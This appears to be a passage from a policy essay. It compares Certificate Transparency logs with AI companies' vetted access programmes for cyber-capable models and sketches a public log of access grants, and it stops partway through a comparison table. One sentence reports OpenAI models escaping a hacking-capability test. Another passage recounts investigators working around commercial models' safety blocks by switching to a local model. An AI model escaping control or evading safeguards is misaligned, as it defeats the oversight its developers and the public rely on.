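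The logs matter most on IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. Scanners can try every address on the older system, but IPv6 has far too many, so they need a way to narrow the search. In the 2021 experiment, the IPv6 server with a logged certificate received about 2,700 packets, and an otherwise identical server without one received none. Tanveer and colleagues set up hundreds of common subdomain names but obtained certificates for only 50. No scanner found the subdomains without certificates.

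Many of these visitors mean no harm. Most of the 31,898 internet addresses that contacted the decoys in *Uninvited Guests* contacted only those with a famous brand, such as PayPal, in their names, and nearly 80 per cent of the visitors to those decoys sent a single request. Security companies looking for fake sites would behave like this. Visitors to the other decoys came back more often and asked for files such as login pages. Kondracki and colleagues identified 105 malicious campaigns. Blocking known offenders would have done little to stop them, because only 4.5 per cent of all the visiting addresses were on a blocklist.

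Pletinckx and colleagues considered the extra traffic fairly mild and no cause for concern to administrators. They are right about the volume, but a single visitor can do damage if a site is not ready. Users of WordPress, a popular program for running websites, commonly upload the files first and finish the installation through a web page that asks for no password, so whoever reaches the page first can take over the site. Feisty Duck's *Certificate Transparency Data Is Used to Compromise WordPress Before Installation* reports that attackers were watching the logs for such sites.

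Some sites appear in the logs before their security is fully set up. Kondracki, Ferdman and Nikiforakis (2024), in *Ready or Not, Here I Come*, sampled 1 per cent of the domains appearing in the logs over ten weeks and checked each one immediately and again over the following hours and days. Of 548,238 domains, 200,421 (37 per cent) tightened their security after appearing in the logs, though an attacker could not necessarily have broken into all of them before they did.

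Pletinckx's group found that new sites were no more likely to run server software with known flaws than sites that had just renewed a certificate. But their test compared version numbers, so it would have missed an unfinished WordPress installation. They found more outdated software on neglected sites, which an attacker can also find in the logs by looking for certificates that nobody has renewed.

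### The attempt to hide names

CAs' corporate customers asked for redaction, which means leaving part of a name out of the public entry. According to Entrust's *Certificate Transparency Deployment in 2017* (2016), the IETF had been considering it since 2014. Symantec even ran a special log that hid subdomains. Engineers tried several designs for a planned revision of the CT standard, which Messeri, in *Name Redaction & RFC6962-bis*, sets out:

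1. **Question marks.** The log shows ?.example.com. The owner sees that a certificate exists but cannot tell which server it is for.
2. **Hashes.** The log shows a hash of the hidden label. The owner can hash the names of its own servers and look for a match, but an attacker can do the same with a list of common names.
3. **Hashes with a public salt.** The CA mixes a random value, the salt, into each hash and publishes it in the precertificate. Attackers have to repeat their guesses for every certificate, but they can still make them.
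4. **Hashes with a hidden salt.** Only the final certificate contains the salt. Outsiders who have never seen the certificate cannot test their guesses, but neither can an owner whose name an impostor has used.

These designs kept failing because an owner looking for false certificates knows little that a determined attacker could not guess. If the owner can read a log entry, the attacker usually can too.

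*Policy Discussion* (Sleevi, March 2016) asked CAs, site owners and others what redaction of domain names Chrome should accept. One possible compromise would have let CAs log ?.secret.example.com but not ?.example.com, because a false certificate for a company's main website could otherwise pass for one belonging to its mail server. Supporters of redaction pointed out that the domain name system lets owners decide what happens beneath their domains, and that people generally have to know a name before they can look it up. Peter Bowen knew of large networks, shared by several organisations and physically cut off from the internet, that used public CAs because everyone's machines already trusted them. He saw no good reason to publish the networks' names. Nick Lamb replied that the organisations using such networks should bear the risks themselves instead of imposing them on the rest of the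 web. He also expected CAs to break any redaction rule and then claim they had misunderstood it.

Sleevi thought the hardest problem was what a domain owner could do about a redacted certificate it had not requested. The owner would need to learn the hidden name, but the CA might refuse to reveal it, or might have lost its records or gone out of business. If Chrome required CAs to disclose hidden names to whoever controls the domain, an attacker who hijacked the domain for an hour could demand them all and map the owner's network. Chrome's CT team had found no policy that dealt with both dangers.

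Tom Ritter suggested encrypting each hidden label with a key that the domain owner published. The owner could then read the label without the CA's help, and a hijacker would have to steal the private key to read it. This would have solved much of the problem, but Ritter admitted that it was complicated and that owners could lose their keys. He also admitted that it relied on DNSSEC, a system of signed domain records, and that this was a lot to ask organisations to adopt throughout their networks.

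Mozilla's *CA/CT Redaction*, a summary of the arguments, adds that redaction could not guarantee secrecy. Anyone who came across the full certificate could submit it to a log, making the name permanently public. This had already happened to some redacted certificates. Redaction would also have left the number of certificates visible. Opponents expected cautious companies to hide names by default.

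The working group dropped redaction from the revised standard. Rob Stradling and Eran Messeri wrote it up as a separate IETF draft, which left open whether owners should be able to test their guesses. They last revised the draft in January 2017, and it expired without adoption. That November, Entrust, Comodo and other CAs announced that they would ask for the work to resume (CA/Browser Forum, *New RFC on CT Domain Label Redaction*, 2017). Eric Mill objected that accountability had to come first, since one CA's failure can endanger organisations that have never dealt with it. Chrome began enforcing CT in 2018 with no provision for redaction.

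### Ways to keep a name private

A site owner can still hide names with a wildcard certificate. A certificate for `*.example.com` works for staging.example.com and every other name one level down, but not for longer names such as www.staging.example.com. The log shows only `*.example.com`. However, anyone who steals the private key can impersonate every server the wildcard covers. Giving each server its own wildcard certificate does not remove this risk, because each key still works for all the names.

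An organisation can also run a private CA and install its root on its own machines. Browsers do not require logging for certificates from a private CA. This suits internal systems but is awkward for visitors and business partners, whose devices do not trust the private root.

A third option, getting an unlogged certificate from a public CA, ended in June 2026, when Chrome began requiring public CAs to log the certificates they issue. Companies that used such certificates could set Chrome on their own computers to accept them at particular addresses, as Entrust explained. According to *Logging all public trust TLS/SSL certificates to CT logs*, DigiCert now allows no opt-out, even for test certificates, and directs customers who want secrecy to private alternatives.

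### Does openness do more harm than good?

ForAllSecure's *Certificate Transparency Does More Harm Than Good*, an essay from a company that sells security-testing software, argues that the system surprises site owners. Its author had not found one developer who realised that requesting a certificate would lead to a scan. The essay compares the logs to a live, searchable database of everyone's driving licence, which would expose forgeries but also publish people's names and addresses. Owners cannot opt out, and those who switch to wildcards face a new risk. The essay also complains of "beg bounties", in which people scan newly logged sites for trivial faults and ask the owners for money.

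Mozilla records the usual reply, that server names leak in many other ways and hiding them gives doubtful protection. The honeypot experiments only partly support this, because the unlogged IPv6 decoy had no visitors. Unlike the decoy, real servers have users and links that spread their names, so the reply is convincing for an established public site, which has to withstand strangers anyway. It is less convincing for a site in its first few minutes, when obscurity did give some protection. It also doesn't address the harm to a company whose unannounced product is revealed when a competitor reads the name, however secure the server is.

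Even so, the essay does not show that CT does more harm than good. Owners can prevent much of the damage by securing a site before they request a certificate and by keeping secrets out of the site's name. Without the logs, they would have no comparable way to find false certificates. The essay says there are better ways to provide that protection but does not describe one.

Readable names also help defenders. Scheitle and colleagues found more than 126,000 probable phishing sites in the logs by searching for names that imitated five well-known companies. In *Private Key Leaks*, Ferry and Valadon (2026) traced certificates with leaked private keys to 600 organisations and sent thousands of warnings, but often struggled to reach the owners.

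Google's decision to enforce CT without redaction put the burden of secrecy on the organisations that want it. They have to run a private CA, accept the risks of a wildcard certificate or change how they name their servers, while everyone else keeps a complete public record. This is reasonable for large companies, which can plan for it. Small site owners who have never heard of the logs are more likely to find out about them only after an attacker has used them. The sales representatives and IBM customers whose details ended up in server names had even less choice, because the companies chose those names and requested the certificates.

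## Who gets restricted AI cyber capabilities today, and what record is public?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all limit some cyber capabilities to users they have approved. Each approval, or access grant, is a little like a certificate, because the company checks the applicant in private and a bad choice may harm people it has never dealt with. Certificate authorities now have to put their decisions in public logs, but outsiders learn about access grants from company announcements, help pages and news reports.

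### Why some users get fewer refusals

Much security work looks the same whether a defender or an attacker does it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of asking a model to find vulnerabilities in code, which could help the code's owner fix them or help someone else break in. OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests and uses automated classifiers to look for suspicious activity. These safeguards also hinder honest security staff.

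Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran into this problem in July 2026 while investigating a break-in. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, recounts that its staff wanted AI to help reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. This meant submitting the intruder's commands and exploit code, which the commercial models' safety systems blocked. The staff switched to a Chinese model that they could run on their own machines, and finished the job in hours instead of the usual days. They had been tracing OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities. The incident gave defenders good reason to want fewer refusals, but it also showed OpenAI what its models could do with their safety limits loosened.

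OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the answer to a request can depend on who is asking. By default, GPT-5.5 refused to write a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. For an approved user, the same model wrote the exploit. GPT-5.5 refused to run the exploit against a live server even for an approved user, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive variant, built a tool for the job and tested it on a local copy.

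That second request named a server but included no proof that the user was allowed to attack it. A CA tests control of each domain, whereas OpenAI mainly checks the user, who promises to test only systems they own or have permission to test. OpenAI then monitors for misuse.

### How OpenAI approves a user

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with an automated identity check for individuals and an invitation-only scheme for those who needed more permissive models. In April it added higher tiers. Users in the highest tier could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse security work less often and to analyse compiled programs without their source code (OpenAI, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May, GPT-5.6 Cyber in August and GPT-6 Cyber in November.

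At first, the special models differed from general ones mainly in refusing fewer requests. OpenAI did not expect the May preview to be much more capable than the ordinary GPT-5.5. *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (Axios, 2026) reports that an updated version in June scored 85.6 per cent on CyberGym, a test of whether AI can reproduce known software flaws, against 81.8 per cent for GPT-5.5. Access to GPT-6 Cyber now gives users greater abilities as well as fewer refusals. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used it to build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. The flaws included 588 that were previously unknown. The 948 exploits were more than five times as many as researchers had built in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's general models.

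The programme now goes by the name Daybreak. By late November, OpenAI described these levels of access on its help page:

| Access | Who can apply | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | General models with their usual safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on some general models, for defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware |
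| Daybreak Red | Businesses, with a separate approval | Fewer refusals on the strongest general models, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber, for authorised test attacks and writing exploits |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations, with a further approval | OpenAI's newest cyber model |

An individual who wants Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key. The key is a small device that holds a sign-in secret nobody can copy, so a stolen password alone is not enough to take over an approved account. OpenAI may ask an organisation about its security capabilities, its planned work and the workspace it will use. Red requires stronger verification, and organisations that use GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's programming interface can connect only from approved network addresses.

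After OpenAI approves an organisation, an administrator of the organisation's account still has to turn Daybreak on for particular staff or projects, and users usually have to select it for each request. The organisation therefore chooses which of its people get access. Some safeguards remain even under Red.

In April OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" and said it wanted to avoid deciding arbitrarily who got access. Some of its criteria are objective, such as whether an applicant has a security key. But OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which is a matter of judgement and probably favours large, well-known firms.

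Individuals cannot apply for Red, although OpenAI has made a few exceptions. Someone like Wayne, the pseudonymous researcher who exposed eMudhra's guessable keys, would have to reveal their identity to OpenAI to get Blue, and join an approved organisation to get any access beyond Blue.

OpenAI has also tried to reach defenders who have less money. In September 2026 it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for essential services (OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). A week later it agreed to waive licence fees and halve usage charges for American federal, state, local and tribal governments (OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*). Organisations that receive these discounts still need approval.

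### Use that OpenAI cannot see

OpenAI warned in April that it might limit its permissive models in two cases, because it could know less about who was using them and why. The first is zero data retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI does not keep a customer's prompts or the model's answers. The second is access through another company's cloud service.

OpenAI offers Blue and Red through Amazon's cloud service. Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention by default, but a customer can have both. To use GPT-6 Cyber, a project with zero data retention must set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing.

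Daybreak customers may not resell their access or build it into products for others. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a separate partner programme that lets security companies do so, which puts the models into products and services that defenders already use. A hospital could benefit from the models through its security supplier, presumably without applying to OpenAI. Even a complete list of OpenAI's direct customers would therefore leave out many organisations that rely on its cyber models.

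### Anthropic's chosen partners

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave Mythos Preview to a much smaller group of about 40 organisations, warning that the model was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release widely (Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026)). Anthropic picked the partners under a programme called Project Glasswing. By June it had expanded the programme to roughly 200 organisations, including the US government, and the model had identified thousands of vulnerabilities, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026).

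Outsiders learned some of the partners' names from the press. Constantin names Cisco, which makes network equipment, and Dragos, which protects industrial systems. The first 40 partners included at least two federal bodies, and Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* adds that the National Security Agency was testing Mythos. The agency was doing so even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over AI safeguards.

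OpenAI was courting the same agencies. It demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 federal cyber defenders and began briefing US partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. A source told Axios that government and commercial applicants went through the same vetting.

### Two weeks in June

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on national security grounds. Anthropic had released both only days earlier and had presented Fable as a safer version of Mythos. To comply, it took both models offline, so Americans lost access too (O'Brien (2026), Associated Press, in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*).

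Dragos and Cisco, both American companies, confirmed that they still had access to the older Mythos Preview, but ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access. Constantin's article attributes the difference to the export rule rather than to merit. If the aim was to arm defenders and exclude attackers, nationality was a crude test, because ENISA is a public body that exists for defence.

On 26 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter allowing it to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners". Reuters saw the letter, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the partners number more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. A bank's customers cannot tell from a number and a general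 description whether the bank is on the list, nor can a rejected company tell which of its competitors got in.

The same day, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol would at first go only to a small group of partners approved by the Trump administration, which had asked for the restriction. OpenAI said this kind of government process should not become the long-term default. Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order that let federal officials examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order called companies' participation voluntary, and officials had not yet worked out the details. OpenAI released Sol more widely in July.

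Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, said almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the action against Anthropic, which the government had justified on national security grounds. Anthropic had given the public reason to worry when it warned of what Mythos could do, but Fable was supposed to be the safer version, and it was still unavailable two weeks later.

### The programmes since the summer

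In September, Google announced its Fairwind Program, which offers governments and trusted partners limited access to its cyber defence tools (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). At the start of October, Google gave trusted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual cyber guardrails. Developers, businesses and consumers would get Argon later (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*).

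Google did much the same with Gemini 4 Carbon at the end of the month. *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that vetted defenders would get the model first. Fairwind therefore gives defenders earlier access to new models as well as fewer refusals.

OpenAI has moved closer to Anthropic's cautious approach for its strongest models. In August it delayed Astra after tests showed that the model had reached critical hacking abilities, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber to a handful of approved Red customers and planned to extend it to the rest over the following weeks. At the end of the month, OpenAI still required a separate approval, according to its help page.

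Anthropic's Glasswing was still running in November. Shao describes it as giving vetted users capabilities that the company's public models might block.

### How widely should companies grant access?

When OpenAI expanded its programme in April, it argued that deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves was neither practical nor appropriate. It wanted automated checks to admit as many legitimate defenders as possible. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, gave local water utilities as an example of who would benefit. OpenAI was contrasting a hand-picked list with a test that anyone could try to pass, although it weakens its own objection to central decisions by deciding who may use GPT-6 Cyber. Blue comes fairly close to such a test, but Red is much further from it.

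The argument for limiting access to a small group is that software takes time to repair. If GPT-6 Cyber can find 588 unknown flaws in Linux and exploit them, an attacker with the same model could probably find many of them too. The danger lasts until developers have written the fixes and users have installed them. Giving the model first to organisations that maintain widely used software lets them fix flaws for everybody. Each additional user also adds an account that someone could steal or an employee could misuse.

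Ondrejka, the technology chief of Onebrief, accepts this danger even though he wants more access for defenders. Onebrief makes planning software for military commands, and he acknowledges that it has a commercial interest in the access rules. He notes that verification does not stop an intruder with stolen credentials. He mainly complains that attackers use whatever works, while American defenders must wait for authorisation, procurement and audits.

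Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that strong cyber capabilities should be widely available in closed models, with monitoring, abuse detection and a rapid response to misuse. He reasons that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. Attackers already have open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, and these are only a few months behind the best closed ones. Attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, where dedicated teams would monitor and block them.

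He adds that skilled attackers can already get into any organisation they want. Many networks have unprotected administration pages, outdated software and accounts without a second sign-in check, and he wants defenders to use AI to fix these problems. He also notes that AI had so far mostly helped attackers with familiar tactics such as phishing.

His point about skilled attackers is less reassuring than it sounds, because a strong model might help unskilled attackers more. He was writing in July, four months before OpenAI reported the results of GPT-6 Cyber. His safeguard also depends on companies seeing what their customers do, which zero data retention makes harder. Still, he is right that restricting closed models does nothing to stop people downloading open models.

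Giving a small group a short head start seems justified when a new model can find hundreds of serious, unfixed flaws. The case weakens over time, because attackers will get similar abilities from open-weight models while defenders outside the group still lack access. The case also depends on whether the chosen organisations use the time to fix flaws, which outsiders can't judge without some information about the programmes.

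### What outsiders can find out

OpenAI publishes its tiers, its account rules and the general factors it considers, and it has named some participants. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists 17 companies that had signed up to support the programme, including Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Cisco, Cloudflare and NVIDIA, but does not specify which models each could use. OpenAI also named two government bodies to which it had given GPT-5.4-Cyber for testing, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute.

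The figures for the programmes' sizes are rough. In April OpenAI said it was expanding to "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams, which is as much a goal as a count. The press reported about 40 Glasswing organisations in April and about 200 in June. Google describes Fairwind's users as governments and trusted partners, and an outsider could not tell from that description whether a particular company had joined.

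OpenAI tells the people it turns down very little. It says its support staff cannot override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. Some applicants may try again, but the help pages do not mention an appeal to anyone outside the company. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions, which the help pages do not list. OpenAI has a good reason not to explain the checks fully, since doing so would help impostors pass them, but that reason does not apply to publishing how many people it turned down or where Daybreak is unavailable.

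OpenAI has published a notice saying that it found and corrected a technical fault in its identity checks and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. It apologised for the disruption and asked the users to apply again, but did not promise to readmit them. The notice does not include the number of accounts or a description of the fault. Outsiders cannot tell whether the fault let in people who should have failed the check, or whether anyone misused that access.

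OpenAI told its users about a fault in the check that decides who gets fewer refusals for security work, but gave the public no way to judge how serious the fault was. A certificate authority with a similar fault would have to explain it publicly, as Let's Encrypt did for a much smaller lapse.

News of who had lost or kept Glasswing access in June came from a Bloomberg report and from companies willing to confirm their own status. Any organisation could choose to say nothing.

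To judge whether a company chooses its users well, outsiders would also need to know how many approved users broke the rules, how the company found out and how quickly it cut them off. Part of OpenAI's November announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, covers detecting misuse and blocking high-risk activity. Threat-intelligence work by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft helps show what attackers in general are doing, and Saxe draws on it for his claim that they mostly use AI for familiar tactics.

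## What would a public log of AI access grants record, and who could check it?

A public log of access grants would record which organisations an AI company had approved, for which models, on what grounds and until when. Keeping such a log would be fairly easy, because the methods behind Certificate Transparency work for any kind of record, but checking the entries would be much harder. The owner of example.com knows whether it requested a certificate, but no outsider knows whether a company that OpenAI has approved is a genuine defender.

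Nobody seems to have published a proposal for a public log of individual grants, so the design below adapts CT. Earlier proposals for AI registers concern models, not their users. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, called for a simple national registration process. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposed requiring developers to report advanced models to a government database before releasing them.

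More recent work does deal with access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would require identity checks, logging and revocation for the most capable systems, so that someone is accountable for every use. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) proposes that AI companies set up schemes that give priority to defenders in allied countries, and the software trade group BSA (2026) also wants trusted defenders to get access first. A company could do all this without publishing the names of those given access.

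Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, comes closest with its call for a public framework setting out who is eligible for early access. A rejected applicant could learn from public rules what it had to prove, but not whether the company had applied the same rules to the applicant's competitors.

### Who could prove a grant wrong?

The Certificate Transparency project suggests using tamper-evident logs for any organisation that has to publish its actions. It also warns that people often put everything in a log without working out who will check it. Trillian's *Claimant Model*, part of the documentation for a widely used log program, can help designers avoid this mistake by describing who relies on whom. A claimant makes a claim, and a believer relies on it to do something they would not do if it were false. A verifier can check whether the claim is true, and reports false claims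 to an arbiter, who acts on them.

Trillian's documentation fills in these roles for certificates. The last column does the same for access grants:

| Role | Certificate | Access grant |
|---|---|---|
| **Claimant** | The CA | The AI company |
| **Claim** | "I have authority to certify this key for this domain" | "This organisation is who it claims to be, meets our criteria and will use the model for defence" |
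| **Believer** | The browser, which connects to the site | The AI company's own systems, which refuse fewer requests |
| **Verifier** | The domain's owner | Nobody, for the claim as a whole |
| **Arbiter** | The browser maker, which can stop trusting the CA | The AI company, unless a government steps in |

An AI company both makes the claim and acts on it, so no separate party can refuse to honour a bad grant. Logs can still exist without a formal arbiter. Sigsum's *Claimant model* describes a system that logs fingerprints of published data. The system has no official arbiter and relies on the damage a false claim would do to the publisher's reputation.

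A more serious problem is that most readers of a log of access grants could not check its claims. According to Trillian's *Claimant Model*, the main purpose of a log is to bring every claim that anyone relies on to somebody who can check it. Google's log for the Go programming language makes checking easy. It records a fingerprint for each version of a software package, and transparency.dev notes that anyone can check that no version has two different fingerprints.

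A claim also has to be falsifiable, meaning evidence could show it to be wrong. *The Architecture of Accountability*, a talk by Google security engineer Blauzvern, gives a joking example of an unfalsifiable claim, that the text editor Vim is better than its rival Emacs. "This organisation is a trustworthy defender" has some of the same weakness, because it is partly a prediction about what its staff will do and partly an opinion about who deserves help.

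A broad claim is easier to check when it is split into smaller ones. Google TrustFabric's *The Claimant Model* does this for software updates from an imaginary phone maker, whose own security team checks the update's fingerprint and version number while an outside security company looks for malware. An AI company could likewise state that an organisation applied for access, passed an identity check on a certain date and gave its staff physical security keys. Somebody could test each of those statements, but not whether the organisation deserved access.

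### A log entry for a water company

The second column of this table is an invented example of an entry, in which an AI company has approved a utility, Northmoor Water, to use a cyber model.

| Field | Invented entry | Nearest equivalent in a certificate | Who could show that it was false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Organisation** | Northmoor Water, with its company registration number | Domain name | Northmoor; anyone who looks it up in the company register |
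| **Tier** | May write exploits | None | Northmoor, from what the model agrees to do |
| **Model** | Example Cyber 3 | None | Northmoor |
| **Purpose** | Testing its own treatment plants | None | Northmoor's staff; perhaps the water regulator |
| **Criteria met** | Identity check on 2 March 2027; security keys for all users | Level of checking, such as extended validation | Northmoor, in part; an auditor with the AI company's files |
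| **Start** | 10 March 2027 | Start date | Northmoor; anyone, if the entry joined the log later |
| **Expiry** | 10 September 2027 | Expiry date | Northmoor, if its access continued |
| **Revocation** | 4 June 2027, after staff shared an account | None in the log, since CAs announce revocations separately | Northmoor; former staff |

Because a log only grows, the company would record the revocation as a new entry that refers to the first. A renewal would also need a new entry, so the company could not quietly change the expiry date. Entries should record who made the decision. When OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners approved by the Trump administration, the government was in effect one of the claimants.

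The AI company could keep the log itself. *Building a Transparent Keyserver* (Valsorda, 2025) describes a service whose operator both vouches for people's encryption keys and runs the log that records them. The user's software rejects a key unless it comes with proof that it is in the log. An AI company's log would need outsiders to co-sign its tree, as in newer CT designs, so that the company could not show different versions to different readers.

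An AI company that has spent days vetting an organisation can wait for the log entry to appear before it switches on access, since it doesn't need to act as quickly as a CA. The log therefore would not need signed promises to add an entry later, like CT's SCTs, which Trillian's *Claimant Model In-Depth* advises against as a default for new systems.

### What the entry would expose

The log would work best against impersonation. If a criminal applied in Northmoor's name and passed the identity check, the real Northmoor would be in the same position as a domain owner who finds an unauthorised certificate. It would know that it had never applied and would have every reason to complain. It would also be easier to warn than most domain owners, because the AI companies' programmes have only hundreds or thousands of members. One volunteer could read the whole log and write to every organisation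 in it.

For most other faults, the grantee is poorly placed to check the log. A domain owner is a likely victim of a false certificate, but an organisation that should not have been approved benefits from the mistake. Its contract may also restrict what it can say. Anthropic's agreement with its Glasswing partners limited how they could share information about vulnerabilities. Josh Gottheimer, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked the company to drop those limits and later praised it for acting, according to his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*.

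Rivals have a better motive for exposing favouritism. A water company that had been turned down could ask why Northmoor got access with the same security keys and the same kind of work. Legislators could use the log too. After the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, House members had to ask the Commerce Department what criteria it would use to lift the restrictions, according to a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). With a log, they could have asked about particular organisations.

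The log would rarely provide conclusive evidence of favouritism. It would not show rejected applicants, and naming them would be unfair, though the company could publish the number of refusals in each sector. The evidence would also be weak if the company described its criteria so vaguely that almost any decision fitted them.

Publication might still prevent some favours. Trillian's longer guide argues that someone under pressure might make a false claim "just this one time" if only one person relying on it would ever see it, but would expect an investigation if everyone could see it. An AI company might find it easier to refuse an important customer or a government official if the grant had to appear in a public log.

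A public log would partly reveal lapsed vetting. Anyone could see that the AI company had renewed Northmoor's access three times based on one old identity check. But if the grant expired and no renewal followed, only Northmoor and the company would know whether the account still worked. When OpenAI found the fault in its identity checks, a log would have shown how many accounts it closed and how long they had been open, even if the entries omitted names.

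A grant missing from the log would be the hardest fault to find. Chrome rejects a certificate without SCTs, but an organisation's access would still work if it was not logged. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) faces the same difficulty in its design for a public log of secret court orders that let US law enforcement agencies obtain people's data from technology companies. A company that received an unlogged request could tell the judge, but if it colluded with the agency, the log would not reveal the omission, and a court would have to notice it when someone presented the data as evidence.

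Access grants have no equivalent of that court hearing, so outsiders would depend on leaks. A log would at least make leaks more useful. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the US government's civilian cyber defence agency had received the model about a week earlier. If Anthropic had kept a complete public log, readers could have looked for the agency's entry, and a missing entry would have suggested that either the story or the log was wrong.

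No version of the log would show what Northmoor did with the model. Northmoor's entry would look the same if an engineer were using the account to break into another utility, or if a thief had stolen the engineer's password and security key.

### Open, sealed or counted

In the example so far, anyone can read Northmoor's name. An AI company could instead seal the entries and open them later, or publish only totals.

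To seal an entry, the company would publish a commitment, a value that fixes the entry's contents without revealing them. *Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (2022) compares this to a lockbox. Nobody can read or change the message inside, and whoever has the key can later open the box in front of others to show what it always contained. A simple way to make a commitment is to join the entry to a long random number and publish a hash of the two. To open it, the company releases the entry and the random number, and anyone can hash them and compare the result with the published hash.

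The random number serves the same purpose as the hidden salt in the proposals for redacting domain names. Without it, an attacker could hash a likely entry for every water company in the country and look for matches.

A sealed entry stops the company from rewriting its records after something goes wrong. If someone used Northmoor's account in an attack, the company could not change the date of the identity check or add a false revocation dated the week before. But the seal does not guarantee that the entry is true, because the company could have sealed false information in the first place.

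Somebody also has to open the entries. In the court system that Frankle and colleagues studied, judges often forget to unseal orders when the secrecy period ends, so temporary secrecy can become permanent. Their design makes the judge publish the expiry date next to each commitment. AI companies could do the same, and everyone would see if an entry was still closed after its date. The rules would have to treat losing the random number needed to open an entry as a failure to open it, because companies would otherwise have an incentive to lose these numbers.

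Auditors could read the entries sooner. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside experts check AI companies' safety claims using secure access to non-public information. Such an auditor could compare the log with the list of accounts that actually have reduced safeguards, which is probably the best way to find missing grants. The public would have to trust the auditor, and should be cautious about doing so because auditors approved DigiNotar. Government officials could also check the log, but they might not be free to report what they found. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a secret US review process that binds participants to confidentiality.

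If the log were a plain list of sealed entries, it would lose its main strength, because Northmoor could not recognise an entry that an impostor had obtained in its name. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) addresses a similar problem in arms control. It proposes that North Korea commit to a full list of its nuclear sites and reveal them one at a time. The scheme divides the map into 151,200 points and gives each one a fixed place in a Merkle tree, the structure that CT logs use. Each place holds a commitment either to the details of a site or to there being no site, and outsiders cannot tell which.

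If the United States suspected a particular location, North Korea could open the entry for that location and prove whether it had declared a site there. The proof would need 18 hashes, one for each level of the tree, and would reveal nothing about any other location. A later paper, *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), also uses sealed declarations that a country opens only when challenged.

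An AI company could give every registered company a place in such a tree. Northmoor could then ask about its own name and get a proof that the AI company had or had not recorded a grant. The AI company could lie by sealing "no grant" at Northmoor's place in the tree, but an impostor who got access in Northmoor's name would normally have deceived the AI company too, so it would have no reason to lie. Every place in the tree looks the same, so outsiders couldn't count the grants, and the AI company would have to publish the number separately.

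Publishing only totals would reveal the least. Technology companies have long done this for surveillance requests. In 2016 Google received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement agencies, affecting 57,392 accounts, and Microsoft received 9,907, affecting 24,288 users. Frankle and colleagues value these reports but think they show very little of what happens. Similar reports on AI access could show how many organisations applied, how many were approved and how many later lost access, but Northmoor could not learn from them that someone had used its name.

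AI companies could also calculate joint totals without showing each other their customer lists, using a technique called secure multiparty computation. Frankle and colleagues apply it to courts. In their design, hundreds of judges split their figures into encoded shares, and twelve appeal courts combine the shares into national statistics. The technique ensures that the figures are added correctly, but an AI company could still enter a false one.

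The choice of design decides who could find each fault:

| Fault | Open names | Sealed entries | Totals only |
|---|---|---|---|
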